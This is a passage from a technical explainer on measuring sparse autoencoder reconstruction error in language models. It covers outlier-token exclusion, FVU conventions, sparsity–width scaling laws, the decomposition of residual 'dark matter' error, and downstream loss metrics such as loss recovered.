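### Leaving tokens out, or rescaling them

The simplest fix is to leave the massive activations out of the score. Cagnetta and Acevedo discard the special token at the start of the text, if the model has one, and then any token whose squared length is more than 20 times the layer's median. In the five-token example, the median squared length is 101, so the cutoff is 2,020. This removes only the fifth token and restores the explained variance to 75%.

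On real data, the rule removed at most 0.4% of tokens for four of the five models and at most 0.9% for the smallest, Pythia-160M. It changed the score by less than 0.03 for every model except Qwen3-8B, where the excluded tokens accounted for most of the error. Cagnetta and Acevedo say the exact threshold doesn't matter, because a wide gap separates the two groups of tokens.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* supports this for *Qwen-Scope*. The Qwen Team didn't specify the cutoff it used in training, so the paper tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. Each cutoff removed about 0.8% of activations at the layers tested, and the ratio of content FVU to total FVU fell from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03. (A cutoff of 20 times the median *squared* length, as in the rule of Cagnetta and Acevedo, corresponds to a length only about 4.5 times the median, assuming the same median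 token.)

Dropping only the first token is not always enough. This cut the first principal component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Checking the lengths of the activations is better than relying on their positions.

Alternatively, researchers can rescale every activation to length 1 before computing errors, as Gao and colleagues do, so that no token can dominate the error because its activation is long. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the ratio of content FVU to total FVU was 10.9 in the original activation space and 1.03 after normalisation. The normalised score is fairer across tokens, but it measures something slightly different, because the language model uses activations at their original lengths.

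### When the choice changes a comparison

The choice of formula often makes no difference to how SAEs rank on the same activations. If the denominator is fixed, explained variance is a constant minus a multiple of the squared error, so the SAE with the lowest squared error also has the highest explained variance. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) checked rankings across its benchmark and found rank correlations of −0.99 to −1.00 between squared error and explained variance, and −0.97 to −0.99 between squared error and cosine similarity. The correlations are negative because a low error corresponds to a high score on the other two measures.

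The ranking of SAEs can change when the formula weights directions differently. In one comparison for Qwen-2.5-7B, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs on whitened activations, which are rescaled to make the variance more nearly equal across directions. Content error was 39.4% lower than for a standard SAE, but total error was 2.4 times as high, so total FVU alone would favor the standard SAE.

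Comparisons between models or layers are harder because the denominators also differ. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses explained variance as its main measure because its activations were centred but not rescaled, so the size of the raw error depended on their scale. Its SAE reached an explained variance of 0.9978 on test images. Explained variance does not depend on scale, but a reader would still need to know whether a few directions or image patches account for most of the variance.

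### A disagreement over GPT-2

These choices can cause confusion, as they did with a set of openly released SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. A researcher who hadn't trained them tried to reproduce the published scores with separate evaluation code and got noticeably different values for the squared error and other metrics.

Much of the difference in squared error came from scale factors. The first researcher divided the squared error by the variance of the activations in each batch, and the second did not. Both also averaged over coordinates instead of summing, which divided their errors by 768 for GPT-2 small and by 512 for the model the second researcher's SAEs were trained on. This made both sets of losses look misleadingly low to anyone expecting the usual definition. For example, a value of 0.11 averaged over 768 coordinates becomes about 84 when summed.

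The second researcher's measurements also show why raw squared error is hard to compare across layers. The error was ten times as high at layer 7 (1.1) as at layer 1 (0.11). Explained variance fell from 92% to 82%, so the unexplained share slightly more than doubled, from 8% to 18%. Most of the tenfold increase therefore came from larger variance at layer 7.

The two also found that the first researcher's code had not subtracted the mean before calculating the variance. Correcting this barely changed the explained variance at the layers they checked, so failing to subtract the mean is not always as serious as in the four-token example. The researchers had reported different values for the model's prediction loss when it ran on the reconstructions, because one had used passages of 128 tokens and the other much longer ones. When both used 128 tokens, the results matched.

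The second researcher suggested reporting the percentage of variance explained instead, and also objected to dividing by the variance during training. If the activations become α times as large, the normalised error stays the same but the L1 penalty grows by a factor of α, because the latents' values grow too. The penalty then counts for more in layers with larger activations. Leaving the squared error unnormalised doesn't solve this, since the error grows by a factor of α² and the penalty only by α. The researcher preferred to train on the length of the error without squaring it, so that both terms grow by the same factor.

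*FineScope* (2025) instead trains on an FVU-style loss and argues that this makes the weights on the sparsity and auxiliary terms easier to transfer between layers. Which view is right depends on the penalty. If the penalty counts active latents, as in JumpReLU, scaling the activations leaves it unchanged, so dividing the error by the variance keeps the balance between error and penalty. With an L1 penalty, the objection holds. A training loss that includes either penalty isn't a reconstruction score and shouldn't be reported as one.

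### What to report with the number

Some papers already give most of what a reader needs. Gao and colleagues state that they used layer 8 of GPT-2 small and passages of 64 tokens, and they define their baseline. Karvonen and colleagues specify OpenWebText, 128-token passages, and the exclusion of padding and of the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, because some SAEs never trained on these. A reconstruction score is readable if it comes with the following details, in addition to L0 and width, which limit how low the error can go:

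- **Formula.** State whether the score is a squared error, an FVU, a per-token error or a cosine similarity. For a squared error, specify whether it sums or averages over coordinates. For a ratio, specify whether it divides pooled totals or averages separate ratios.
- **Centring.** Say which mean the denominator uses and which data it comes from. If there is no centring, give the score that the mean alone would get.
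- **Excluded tokens.** Give the rule, the share of tokens it removes, and the score with and without them. If the SAE rescales activations, say whether the error is measured before or after undoing this.
- **Layer.** Name the model, the layer and the point within the layer.
- **Dataset.** Name the text or images, the split and the passage length. The error and the variance both depend on the data, so the same SAE can have a different FVU on another dataset even if its squared error stays the same.

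## How sparsity and dictionary size set the error that can be reached

The error an SAE can reach depends heavily on the number of active latents (L0, or *k*) and the dictionary width (*n*), both of which the researcher chooses. Raising either one makes a lower error possible. If 32 latents can rebuild an activation with a certain error, 33 can do at least as well, because the extra latent can take the value zero. Similarly, a wider dictionary can leave its new directions unused. A low error may therefore reflect a high L0 or a large width rather than a good method, so a fair comparison between two SAEs needs the same L0 and width.

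This argument is about the best error possible. Training doesn't always find it, and a wider SAE sometimes does worse than a narrower one.

### The frontier and how to read it

To show the trade-off, researchers fix the model, layer and width, train several SAEs at different sparsity levels, and measure each one's L0 and FVU on the same tokens. They then plot FVU against L0 to get a curve called the sparsity–reconstruction frontier, which slopes downwards as L0 rises. If one method's curve lies below another's at the same L0, it reconstructs better. A lower FVU at a higher L0 isn't enough to show that a method is better, because the extra active latents might account for the whole improvement.

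McDougall and colleagues made their curves this way, measuring each SAE on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. To compare TopK SAEs with designs that only come close to a target L0, Gao and colleagues interpolated linearly between neighbouring points on logarithmic axes. At a width of 32,768 and the same L0, their TopK SAEs had a lower error than ReLU SAEs and about the same error as Gated SAEs, which determine separately whether a latent is active and how strongly.

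Some of the ReLU SAEs' disadvantage came from shrinkage. To measure how much, Gao and colleagues kept each SAE's decoder and set of active latents fixed and adjusted only the latents' values to minimize the error. The ReLU values tended to increase, and the error fell. But this closed only part of the gap, so the rest must come from which latents fire or from the decoder directions.

Each point on a frontier normally needs its own training run. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, trained TopK SAEs with *k* set to 32, 64 or 128 and then changed *k* at test time. The SAEs performed badly when *k* was smaller than in training, and many of their latents almost stopped firing. A curve made by varying *k* at test time on one ordinary SAE therefore makes the method look worse than it is.

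Balagansky and colleagues avoided this by changing the loss. They reconstructed each activation from its strongest latent, then from its two strongest, and so on up to 128, and trained on the average of these errors. A single SAE trained this way matched or beat the separately trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 up to 128.

### Two settings where low error is worthless

The frontier runs into trouble at both ends. At one end, *k* approaches *d*, the number of coordinates in the activation. Any *d* independent directions can rebuild any activation exactly, whatever the directions mean. In the worked example from the first section, the activation minus the bias was (−1, 2), and using only the second latent left an error of at least 0.16. With two latents the error can be zero:

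$$0.5 \times (1,\ 0) + 2.5 \times (-0.6,\ 0.8) = (-1,\ 2).$$

Every point in that plane equals a positively weighted sum of two of the three directions, so we would learn nothing about the dictionary from a perfect score at *k* = 2.

Gao and colleagues saw this begin to happen in GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 coordinates. When *k* is large, an SAE can reconstruct activations well by learning the *k* directions with the most variance and using them on nearly every token, much like principal component analysis. Latents that fired very often began to appear around *k* = 256 and were common at *k* = 512. At *k* = 512, widening the SAE also changed the error much less, and the latents were noticeably less interpretable. One of the paper's explanation scores was misleadingly good for an SAE with 2,048 latents and *k* = 512, because a latent that fires almost everywhere is trivial to explain.

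At the other extreme, *k* = 1 and the dictionary is enormous. With enough directions, one of them will point almost exactly along any given activation, so a single latent can reconstruct it. In two dimensions, 100 evenly spaced directions keep the squared error below 0.1% of the activation's squared length, since the nearest direction is never more than 1.8 degrees away. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE of this kind would reconstruct perfectly while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting". It would list directions in activation space without breaking activations into parts.

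Nobody could build the full version for a real model, because the number of directions it needs grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. But a partial version is possible, and it matters when comparing dictionaries of different widths.

### Scaling laws for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and fitted formulas to their errors. All the errors are normalised as described in the previous section, so they can be read as FVUs.

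The first formula gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget:

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

Here *C* is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The FVU is about 0.31 when *C* is one ten-millionth, and about 0.24 with 100 times more compute. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the part of the FVU above 0.09 by about 18%. The smallest SAEs did not fit this trend.

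Gao and colleagues call it "arguably unprincipled" to stop training an SAE at the best error for the compute budget, because people want the SAE for its latents. They therefore also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving.

The number of tokens needed to reach convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4 and $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small, where $n$ is the number of latents. At the GPT-4 rate, an SAE ten times as wide needs about 4.5 times as many tokens, which is less than half as many per latent. This trend can't continue forever, because each latent would eventually have almost no data to learn from. Since the compute per token also rises roughly in proportion to width, doubling the width about triples the total compute. The team didn't have enough compute to train its 16-million-latent SAE to convergence.

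A second formula gives the error at convergence for any combination of width and sparsity:

$$L(n,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k)$$

The fitted constants are α = −0.50, $\beta_k$ = 0.26, $\beta_n$ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, while the second doesn't depend on width.

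For *n* = 131,072 and *k* = 32, ln *n* is 11.784 and ln *k* is 3.466. The calculation goes:

1. The first exponent is −0.500 + 0.901 − 0.200 − 1.715 = −1.514, and exp(−1.514) = 0.220.
2. The second exponent is −1.320 − 0.295 = −1.615, and exp(−1.615) = 0.199.
3. The predicted FVU is 0.220 + 0.199 = 0.419.

The same steps give the other entries here:

| Width | *k* = 32 | *k* = 64 | *k* = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
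| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Second term alone | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The row for a million latents probably extrapolates beyond the widths used in the fit.

An SAE with 131,072 latents and *k* = 32 has almost the same predicted FVU as one with 16,384 latents and *k* = 128 (0.42 and 0.43). The smaller SAE has an eighth as many latents but uses four times as many on each token. FVU alone therefore doesn't determine an SAE's dictionary size or sparsity.

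Extra active latents reduce the error much faster than extra width does. At *k* = 32, doubling the width from 131,072 lowers the FVU only from 0.419 to 0.395. Raising *k* to 128 at the original width lowers it to 0.336, and the dictionary would have to be about 19 times as wide to match that at *k* = 32. Width helps more when more latents are active, which is why γ is negative. Each doubling of the width removes about 11% of the first term at *k* = 32 and about 14% at *k* = 128.

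The formula applies only when *k* is small compared with *d*, and its constants apply to only one layer of one model. When Gao and colleagues held *k* at 32 and compared models of different sizes in the GPT-4 family, the larger models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as width increased.

### The constant term

According to the joint formula, no dictionary with *k* = 32 can get below an FVU of 0.199, however wide it is. This surprised Gao and colleagues, who expected the error to approach zero because an infinitely wide SAE can reconstruct anything. They kept the term that sets this limit because both kinds of fit were substantially worse without it.

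The constant term is the level at which the fitted curve flattens out, and no one has trained an SAE wide enough to reach it. A part of the error that shrinks very slowly would look nearly constant over the widths people can train. Gao and colleagues tested an extreme case by training SAEs with *k* = 32 on random Gaussian noise with 768 coordinates. The error fell as about $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for activations from GPT-2 small. At those rates, a dictionary 1,000 times as wide would remove about 83% of the error on the GPT-2 activations but only 24% of the error on noise. If real activations contain something like noise, a formula with a constant term will fit their error well even if that error never stops falling.

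The two GPT-4 fits also give different floors for the error. The floor is 0.09 in the compute formula and between 0.18 and 0.20 in the joint formula for the values of *k* in the table. The joint formula's floor stays above 0.09 for every *k* small enough for the formula to apply. Some difference is unsurprising because the two sets of SAEs followed different training rules, but the discrepancy is a good reason not to quote either figure as the share of GPT-4's activations that SAEs can never explain.

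*The Geometric Wall* reports an experiment on artificial data of known shape, made up of 150 sets of points lying on surfaces in a 128-dimensional space. The SAEs trained on this data had *k* = 32 and between 256 and 4,096 latents. The surfaces differed in dimension (how many independent ways one can move along them) and in how sharply they curved. Dimension was the main predictor of how fast the error fell as width increased, while curvature was the main predictor of the error left at the largest width. The SAEs reconstructed perfectly flat surfaces almost without error.

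The level at which extra width stops helping much depends partly on the shape of the data. This does not show what the leftover error consists of in a real model. The paper does not treat the error at 4,096 latents as the limit for infinite width.

### Why comparing errors across widths is unfair

Gao and colleagues say that comparing errors between SAEs of different widths is unfair, because a wider SAE has a looser information bottleneck. An SAE with *k* = 32 and 131,072 latents describes each token partly by which 32 latents are active. There are about $2^{426}$ possible sets of 32, so the choice alone can carry up to about 426 bits of information, before counting the latents' values. Doubling the width adds about 32 bits, one for each active latent. L0 stays the same, but the SAE can describe every token in more detail, so a lower error is easier to reach even if the new latents correspond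 to nothing in the model.

The extra latents might also be what a researcher wants. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out when a wider SAE learns new features. They treat training as distributing the SAE's *N* latents among the model's features to minimize total loss.

In the simple case, each feature is either present or absent and one latent captures it completely. An SAE with *N* latents then covers the *N* most common features, and each extra latent captures a new one. Suppose the *i*-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$. The remaining loss comes from the rarer features, whose frequencies sum to a total proportional to $N^{-a}$. This is a power law of the kind seen in real SAEs.

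Problems arise with features that vary continuously, such as position on a circle. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to several dozen, with each latent covering a shorter arc. This is a partial version of the *k* = 1 problem because the SAE divides one feature into ever smaller pieces.

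Suppose now that every feature is of this kind and that giving it *m* latents reduces its loss to $m^{-b}$. If *b* is greater than *a*, the number of features found still grows in proportion to *N*. If *b* is smaller than *a*, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+b)/(1+a)}.$$

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.25, for example, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about 6.8 times as many features, and the share of latents used for new features keeps falling. In one simulation where only the most common feature was continuous, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features. Its loss would still have fallen smoothly as the SAE grew.

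Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this, because nobody knows the values of *a* and *b* for a real model. Their derivation also assumes that each latent serves a single feature and that different features occupy perpendicular directions, and they admit real SAEs violate both assumptions. But when the points varied in their distance from the centre as well as their angle, the SAEs did not tile the shape and the loss levelled off early, which counts against the worry. Michaud and colleagues think real features may look more like these points.

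Gao and colleagues found that greater width also generally improved their other tests, including one of whether known properties had a matching latent. These results are much stronger evidence than the drop in error that wider SAEs are better, at least up to a point.

### Whether newer SAEs follow the same pattern

Gao and colleagues first published these fits in 2024, for one layer of a model that outsiders can't inspect. The broad pattern has held up since, but the fitted numbers haven't applied elsewhere.

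*The Geometric Wall* tested the pattern layer by layer on 844 *Gemma Scope* SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A higher L0 lowered the error throughout the network without changing which layers were hardest to reconstruct. Extra width helped a lot near the input, least in the middle layers, and most about five-sixths of the way through. At that depth and *k* = 50, the first term of Gao's formula falls as $n^{-0.181}$, and the exponent for the Gemma models was within about 0.03 of this.

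That agreement is encouraging but rough. Most layers had SAEs of only two widths, too few to fit a constant term. Without that term, the error seems to fall more slowly with width than its reducible part does. The SAEs of different widths also had different training budgets. Six layers had SAEs of at least three widths, enough to fit a constant, and the constant was higher where the activations had higher dimension and curvature.

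McDougall and colleagues' suite for Gemma 3 includes a grid of four widths, from 16,000 to a million latents, and three L0 targets (10, 50 and 150) at four layers of each model. In the 1B model's residual stream, a higher L0 and a greater width each improved reconstruction, as expected, and had little effect on the latents' interpretability scores. FVU was roughly similar for SAEs trained on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream.

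He and colleagues found that raising L0 from 80 to 160 had only a limited effect on explained variance, averaged over layers, in Qwen3-1.7B SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Gao's formula also predicts a modest change over this range, from an FVU of 0.39 to 0.35 at the larger width, so this finding need not conflict with the earlier results.

The clear exception was the attention outputs of layer 2, where the wider SAEs explained relatively little of the variance at both sparsity levels. He et al. suggest that the larger dictionary mostly split features more finely and made training harder. Undertraining may also have contributed, because they list 5 billion training tokens for SAEs of both widths, and at the rate found for GPT-4, an SAE four times as wide needs about 2.5 times as many tokens to converge.

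Studies differ much more in the typical size of the error than in the pattern. Balagansky and colleagues report that a TopK SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and *k* = 64, explained 85.8% of the variance, an FVU of about 0.14. The SAEs that Ognev and colleagues trained on four small language models had FVUs of 0.13 to 0.19. The GPT-4 formula gives 0.40 for the width and *k* of the Gemma SAE.

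An FVU of 0.14 on a small open model is ordinary, and 0.40 on GPT-4 doesn't mean that the SAE was badly trained. Larger models are harder to reconstruct, and these SAEs were also trained at different depths in their models. The scores are calculated differently too, since Gao and colleagues first rescale every activation to length 1, while Balagansky and colleagues use the version of FVU that ignores constant offsets. The most useful reference for a new SAE is another SAE trained on the same layer with the same width and L0.

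The people who release these suites don't recommend the settings with the lowest error. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the post that introduced the Gemma 3 suite, and Google's usage notes both recommend an L0 of 30 to 60 for most users, although the suite includes SAEs with an L0 of 150. The frontier isn't enough to choose an L0, because it shows only how much the error rises when fewer latents are used. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on what the latents are for. An L0 that is too high or too low can also leave a single latent mixing several features.

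## What the remaining error contains and what it does to the model's output

Two SAEs with the same FVU can have different sources of error. One may lack directions for some of the model's features. Another may have the right directions but an encoder that activates the wrong latents or gives them inaccurate values. An L1 penalty makes those values systematically too small. Part of the activation may also be impossible to reconstruct as a sum of a few fixed directions. A wider dictionary would help with missing directions but not necessarily with the other problems, so researchers try to separate the causes by freezing one part of the SAE and changing another.

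### Keeping the dictionary and changing the values

In the worked example from the first section, the encoder turned on only the second latent and left an error of 0.20. Shrinkage caused 0.04 of that. The other 0.16 disappears if the first latent is also active, with the first at 0.5 and the second at 2.5.

The encoder could not have found that solution because it compares each latent with the whole activation separately, and the first latent's dot product with the activation is −1. The first latent becomes useful only after the second has been added to the reconstruction, because the first latent's direction is then the best match for the remaining error, (0.32, 0.24).

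The remaining error of 0.16 comes from the encoder if two latents are allowed per activation. If only one is allowed, no encoder could do better with this dictionary, and the error comes from a missing direction.

Gao and colleagues isolated shrinkage in real SAEs by adjusting only the values of the active latents. TopK SAEs needed smaller adjustments than ReLU SAEs, and theirs did not consistently go up or down, but they still reduced the error noticeably. For both designs, the language model also predicted text better when it ran on the adjusted reconstructions.

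A cheaper test for shrinkage comes from Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They ask what single factor, applied to every reconstruction, would minimize the squared error. If the best factor is 1/γ, then γ is the relative reconstruction bias:

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x}\cdot x]}$$

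A γ of 1 means no overall bias, and a γ below 1 means shrinkage. In the worked example, ignoring the bias vector, γ is 4/4.4, or about 0.91, when the second latent has the encoder's value of 2.0. It is exactly 1 when that latent has the best value, 2.2.

Comparing the lengths of activations and reconstructions directly would be misleading, because when γ is 1,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2.$$

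Even without shrinkage, an imperfect SAE returns vectors that are too short on average. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) found that *Gemma Scope* reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, which is roughly a 19% loss of squared length. An SAE without shrinkage would show the same loss if its squared error were 19% of the activations' squared length, so the 10% figure alone is not evidence of shrinkage.

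Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that, on a one-layer language model, γ was below 1 for ReLU SAEs and fell further as the L1 penalty increased. It was close to 1 for their Gated SAEs, which apply the penalty only to the part that decides whether a latent is active.

"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" tests how much of the Gated SAEs' advantage comes from fixing shrinkage. The test took an ordinary SAE, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and trained only a rescaling and a shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage, but the language model still performed much better with the Gated SAE's reconstructions. The L1 penalty seems to harm the SAE mainly by making it learn worse directions, which adjusting the latents' values afterwards cannot fix.

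### Replacing the encoder

Researchers measure the encoder's full share of the error by keeping the dictionary and choosing the active latents again from scratch. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so it is impractical with hundreds of thousands of latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead used gradient pursuit, which adds one latent at a time and readjusts the values after each addition. The same procedure would reach the two-latent solution in the worked example. They treat its result as a practical upper bound on how well any encoder could do with that dictionary.

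By this measure, Gated SAEs had a smaller encoder problem than ReLU SAEs and somewhat better dictionaries. Surprisingly, when gradient pursuit could use only 10 latents, it did better with dictionaries from SAEs trained at an L0 of about 100 than with those from SAEs trained at an L0 of about 10. Training for very few active latents may harm the dictionary. Another possible explanation in the paper is that ordinary SAEs have many barely active latents that inflate their L0.

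Engels and colleagues tried gradient pursuit on Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, keeping each original encoder's L0. It lowered the FVU by only 3 to 5%. If gradient pursuit comes close to the best possible choice, the encoder accounts for little of the error in these SAEs.

Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger encoder might lower the error by using features that the model itself can't access, so a lower error isn't necessarily an improvement. Rajamanoharan and colleagues regard this as an open question.

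### Dark matter

Engels and colleagues call the variance that SAEs leave unexplained "dark matter". Their main test is a linear regression that predicts the error vector, *x* − $\hat{x}$, from the activation *x*.

Directions missing from the dictionary should produce simple errors. Suppose a model has features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dictionary contains only (1, 0). For an activation (*a*, *b*), the error is (0, *b*), which a fixed linear map can predict perfectly from the activation. A threshold in the encoder produces a jump in the error that no linear map can reproduce. For example, if a latent switches on only above a value of 1, a feature with strength 0.9 leaves an error of 0.9, while a feature with strength 1.1 leaves none.

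Engels and colleagues ran the regression on publicly released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from the Pile, fitted the regression on 150,000, and tested it on the rest. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, and the share was lowest for wide SAEs and those with a high L0. A separate regression, which predicted only the error's squared length, explained 70% to 95% of the variance, so an activation contains a good deal of information about how badly an SAE will reconstruct it.

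The predicted error had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation. If errors were predictable only because of shrinkage, the similarity would be near 1, since each error would be a fraction of the activation and therefore a linear function of it.

The researchers next added the predicted error to the reconstruction and measured what was still unexplained. They call this the nonlinear error. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided L0 was held fixed. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at an L0 of about 60, they fitted

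$$\mathrm{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317},$$

where *W* is the width, and put the nonlinear part at 0.122. They attribute the part that falls with width to features absent from the dictionary. The fit gives these values:

| Width | Absent features | Other linear error | Nonlinear error | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.311 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.251 |
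| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.219 |

Widening the dictionary 64-fold removes nearly three-quarters of the error from features missing from the dictionary, but less than a third of the total error. The nonlinear share of the total rises from 39% to 56%. Wider SAEs also have high error on mostly the same tokens as narrower ones.

The linear and nonlinear error columns are based on the assumption that both errors stay constant at any width. This is an extrapolation, as is the constant term in Gao and colleagues' scaling law. In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as width increased, though there were too few SAEs to be sure.

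The makeup of the nonlinear error is less clear. If it consisted of features the SAE had not yet learned, a new SAE trained on it should be able to find them. Engels and colleagues took one SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about the same size and trained a new SAE on each error. The one trained on nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the one trained on linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These results support the distinction between the two kinds of error, but the differences are modest. The SAE trained on nonlinear error still explained 41% of its variance, so that error has some structure.

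The regression also doesn't show whether nonlinear error comes from the model or from the SAE. The model might represent some properties in a way that no sparse linear sum captures, or the SAE's thresholds might introduce the error, as in the example above. Gradient pursuit left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, which is evidence that a poor encoder isn't the main cause. But gradient pursuit also selects only a few latents, which is itself a nonlinear operation, so this result doesn't rule out the SAE as the source.

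Using the outputs of SAEs from the previous layer and its components, Engels and colleagues could predict 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and up to 10% of the total error. They could predict half of the nonlinear error from the reconstruction of the SAE that produced it, but they warn that this result is partly circular because the reconstruction is used to calculate that error.

### Running the model on the reconstruction

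None of these tests shows whether the missing part affects the language model's predictions. To find out, researchers run the model up to the SAE's layer, replace the activation with its reconstruction, and run the remaining layers. They then compare the resulting predictions with the original ones in one of two ways.

Cross-entropy is the model's ordinary prediction loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers report how much this rises. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full set of probabilities before and after the replacement:

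$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the original probability of token *i*, and $q_i$ is its probability after the replacement.

Cross-entropy and KL divergence can disagree. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and replacing its activations with the SAE's reconstruction changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is correct, the cross-entropy doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0.42. KL divergence better measures whether the SAE has preserved the model's behaviour, while cross-entropy measures whether the model still predicts text well.

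Engels and colleagues applied this test to the linear and nonlinear parts of SAE error, adding each back to the reconstruction separately and measuring how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored roughly as much as its size would suggest, with perhaps slightly more from the linear part. Nonlinear error therefore also affects the model's output.

Squared error predicts these effects well within one family of SAEs. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and changed only the width, both KL divergence and the rise in cross-entropy followed a clean power law in the squared error. The relationship differed for other designs. At an L0 of 128 on GPT-2 small, a TopK SAE raised cross-entropy less than ReLU and Gated SAEs with the same squared error.

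### Loss recovered and its flattering baseline

A rise in cross-entropy is hard to judge by itself, so many papers turn it into a percentage called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}(\text{SAE}) - \mathrm{CE}(\text{original})}{\mathrm{CE}(\text{zeros}) - \mathrm{CE}(\text{original})}$$

CE(SAE) is the cross-entropy when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations. CE(zeros) is the cross-entropy when a vector of zeros replaces every activation at that point (zero ablation). A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that always returns zeros scores 0%.

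Replacing the residual stream with zeros erases almost everything the model has computed so far, so almost any SAE looks good by comparison. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that doing this at layer 20 of Gemma-7B raises the cross-entropy from 2.54 to 19.59. A loss of 19.59 corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of about one in 320 million, which is far worse than guessing at random from any normal vocabulary.

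Zeroing only the output of that layer's MLP or attention block does much less harm, because the residual stream still carries the results of the other layers. The same rise in loss can therefore give wildly different scores. The next table uses the paper's measurements for layer 20 and supposes that an SAE raises the loss by 0.1 in each place:

| Activation replaced | Loss with zeros | Loss recovered |
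|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 19.59 | 99.4% |
| MLP output | 2.69 | 31% |
| Attention output | 2.57 | −233% |

Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 had a loss recovered of 98.2%, but with its reconstructions in place of the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Both figures can be true because the percentage has a large denominator. If a model had a loss of 2.0 normally and 13.0 with its activations replaced by zeros, an SAE could raise the loss to 2.2 and still score 98.2%. Language models improve so slowly with extra compute that making up a difference of this size can take a great deal of it. Gao and colleagues prefer the compute comparison for this reason, although it requires knowing how the model's loss depends on its training compute.

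Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest using the mean activation as the baseline instead of zeros. An SAE with no active latents still returns its bias, which can get a positive score against the zero baseline. Against the mean, its score would be close to zero. They also suggest reporting the plain rise in cross-entropy, which readers can compare across parts of the same model. Within a single part, all these measures rank SAEs identically, so comparisons there are valid with either baseline.

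Loss recovered can even exceed 100%, as the same paper found for SAEs at one attention layer in Gemma-7B. The text used was not identical to Gemma's pretraining data, and replacing that layer's output with its mean lowered the model's loss. An SAE could therefore improve the model's predictions by failing to reproduce the layer's output.

### Whether SAE errors are worse than random ones

In 2024 Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors with random errors of the same size. For each activation in GPT-2 small, he measured the distance to the SAE's reconstruction and picked a random point the same distance from the activation, so both had the same squared error. He then ran the model with each point in place of the original activation and measured the KL divergence from its original predictions over 2 million tokens.

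In the residual stream, the SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions more than the random points did. Their average KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large, depending on the layer. For a separate set of SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

Gurnee ruled out some simple explanations for the gap. Giving an activation the length of its reconstruction, without changing its direction, had almost no effect on the residual-stream results, so shrinkage was not responsible. The gap also remained when he replaced only one token's activation, so it didn't depend on errors building up across a passage. It varied a lot between tokens. Many reconstructions were no worse than a typical random point, but others were much worse.

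If SAEs systematically make the most damaging kind of error, reducing the squared error might do little to preserve the model's behaviour. But Gurnee also saw that his random points might be too easy a comparison, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If activations occupied only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the other 500 had no effect on the model's output, about half of a random error's squared length would be harmless.

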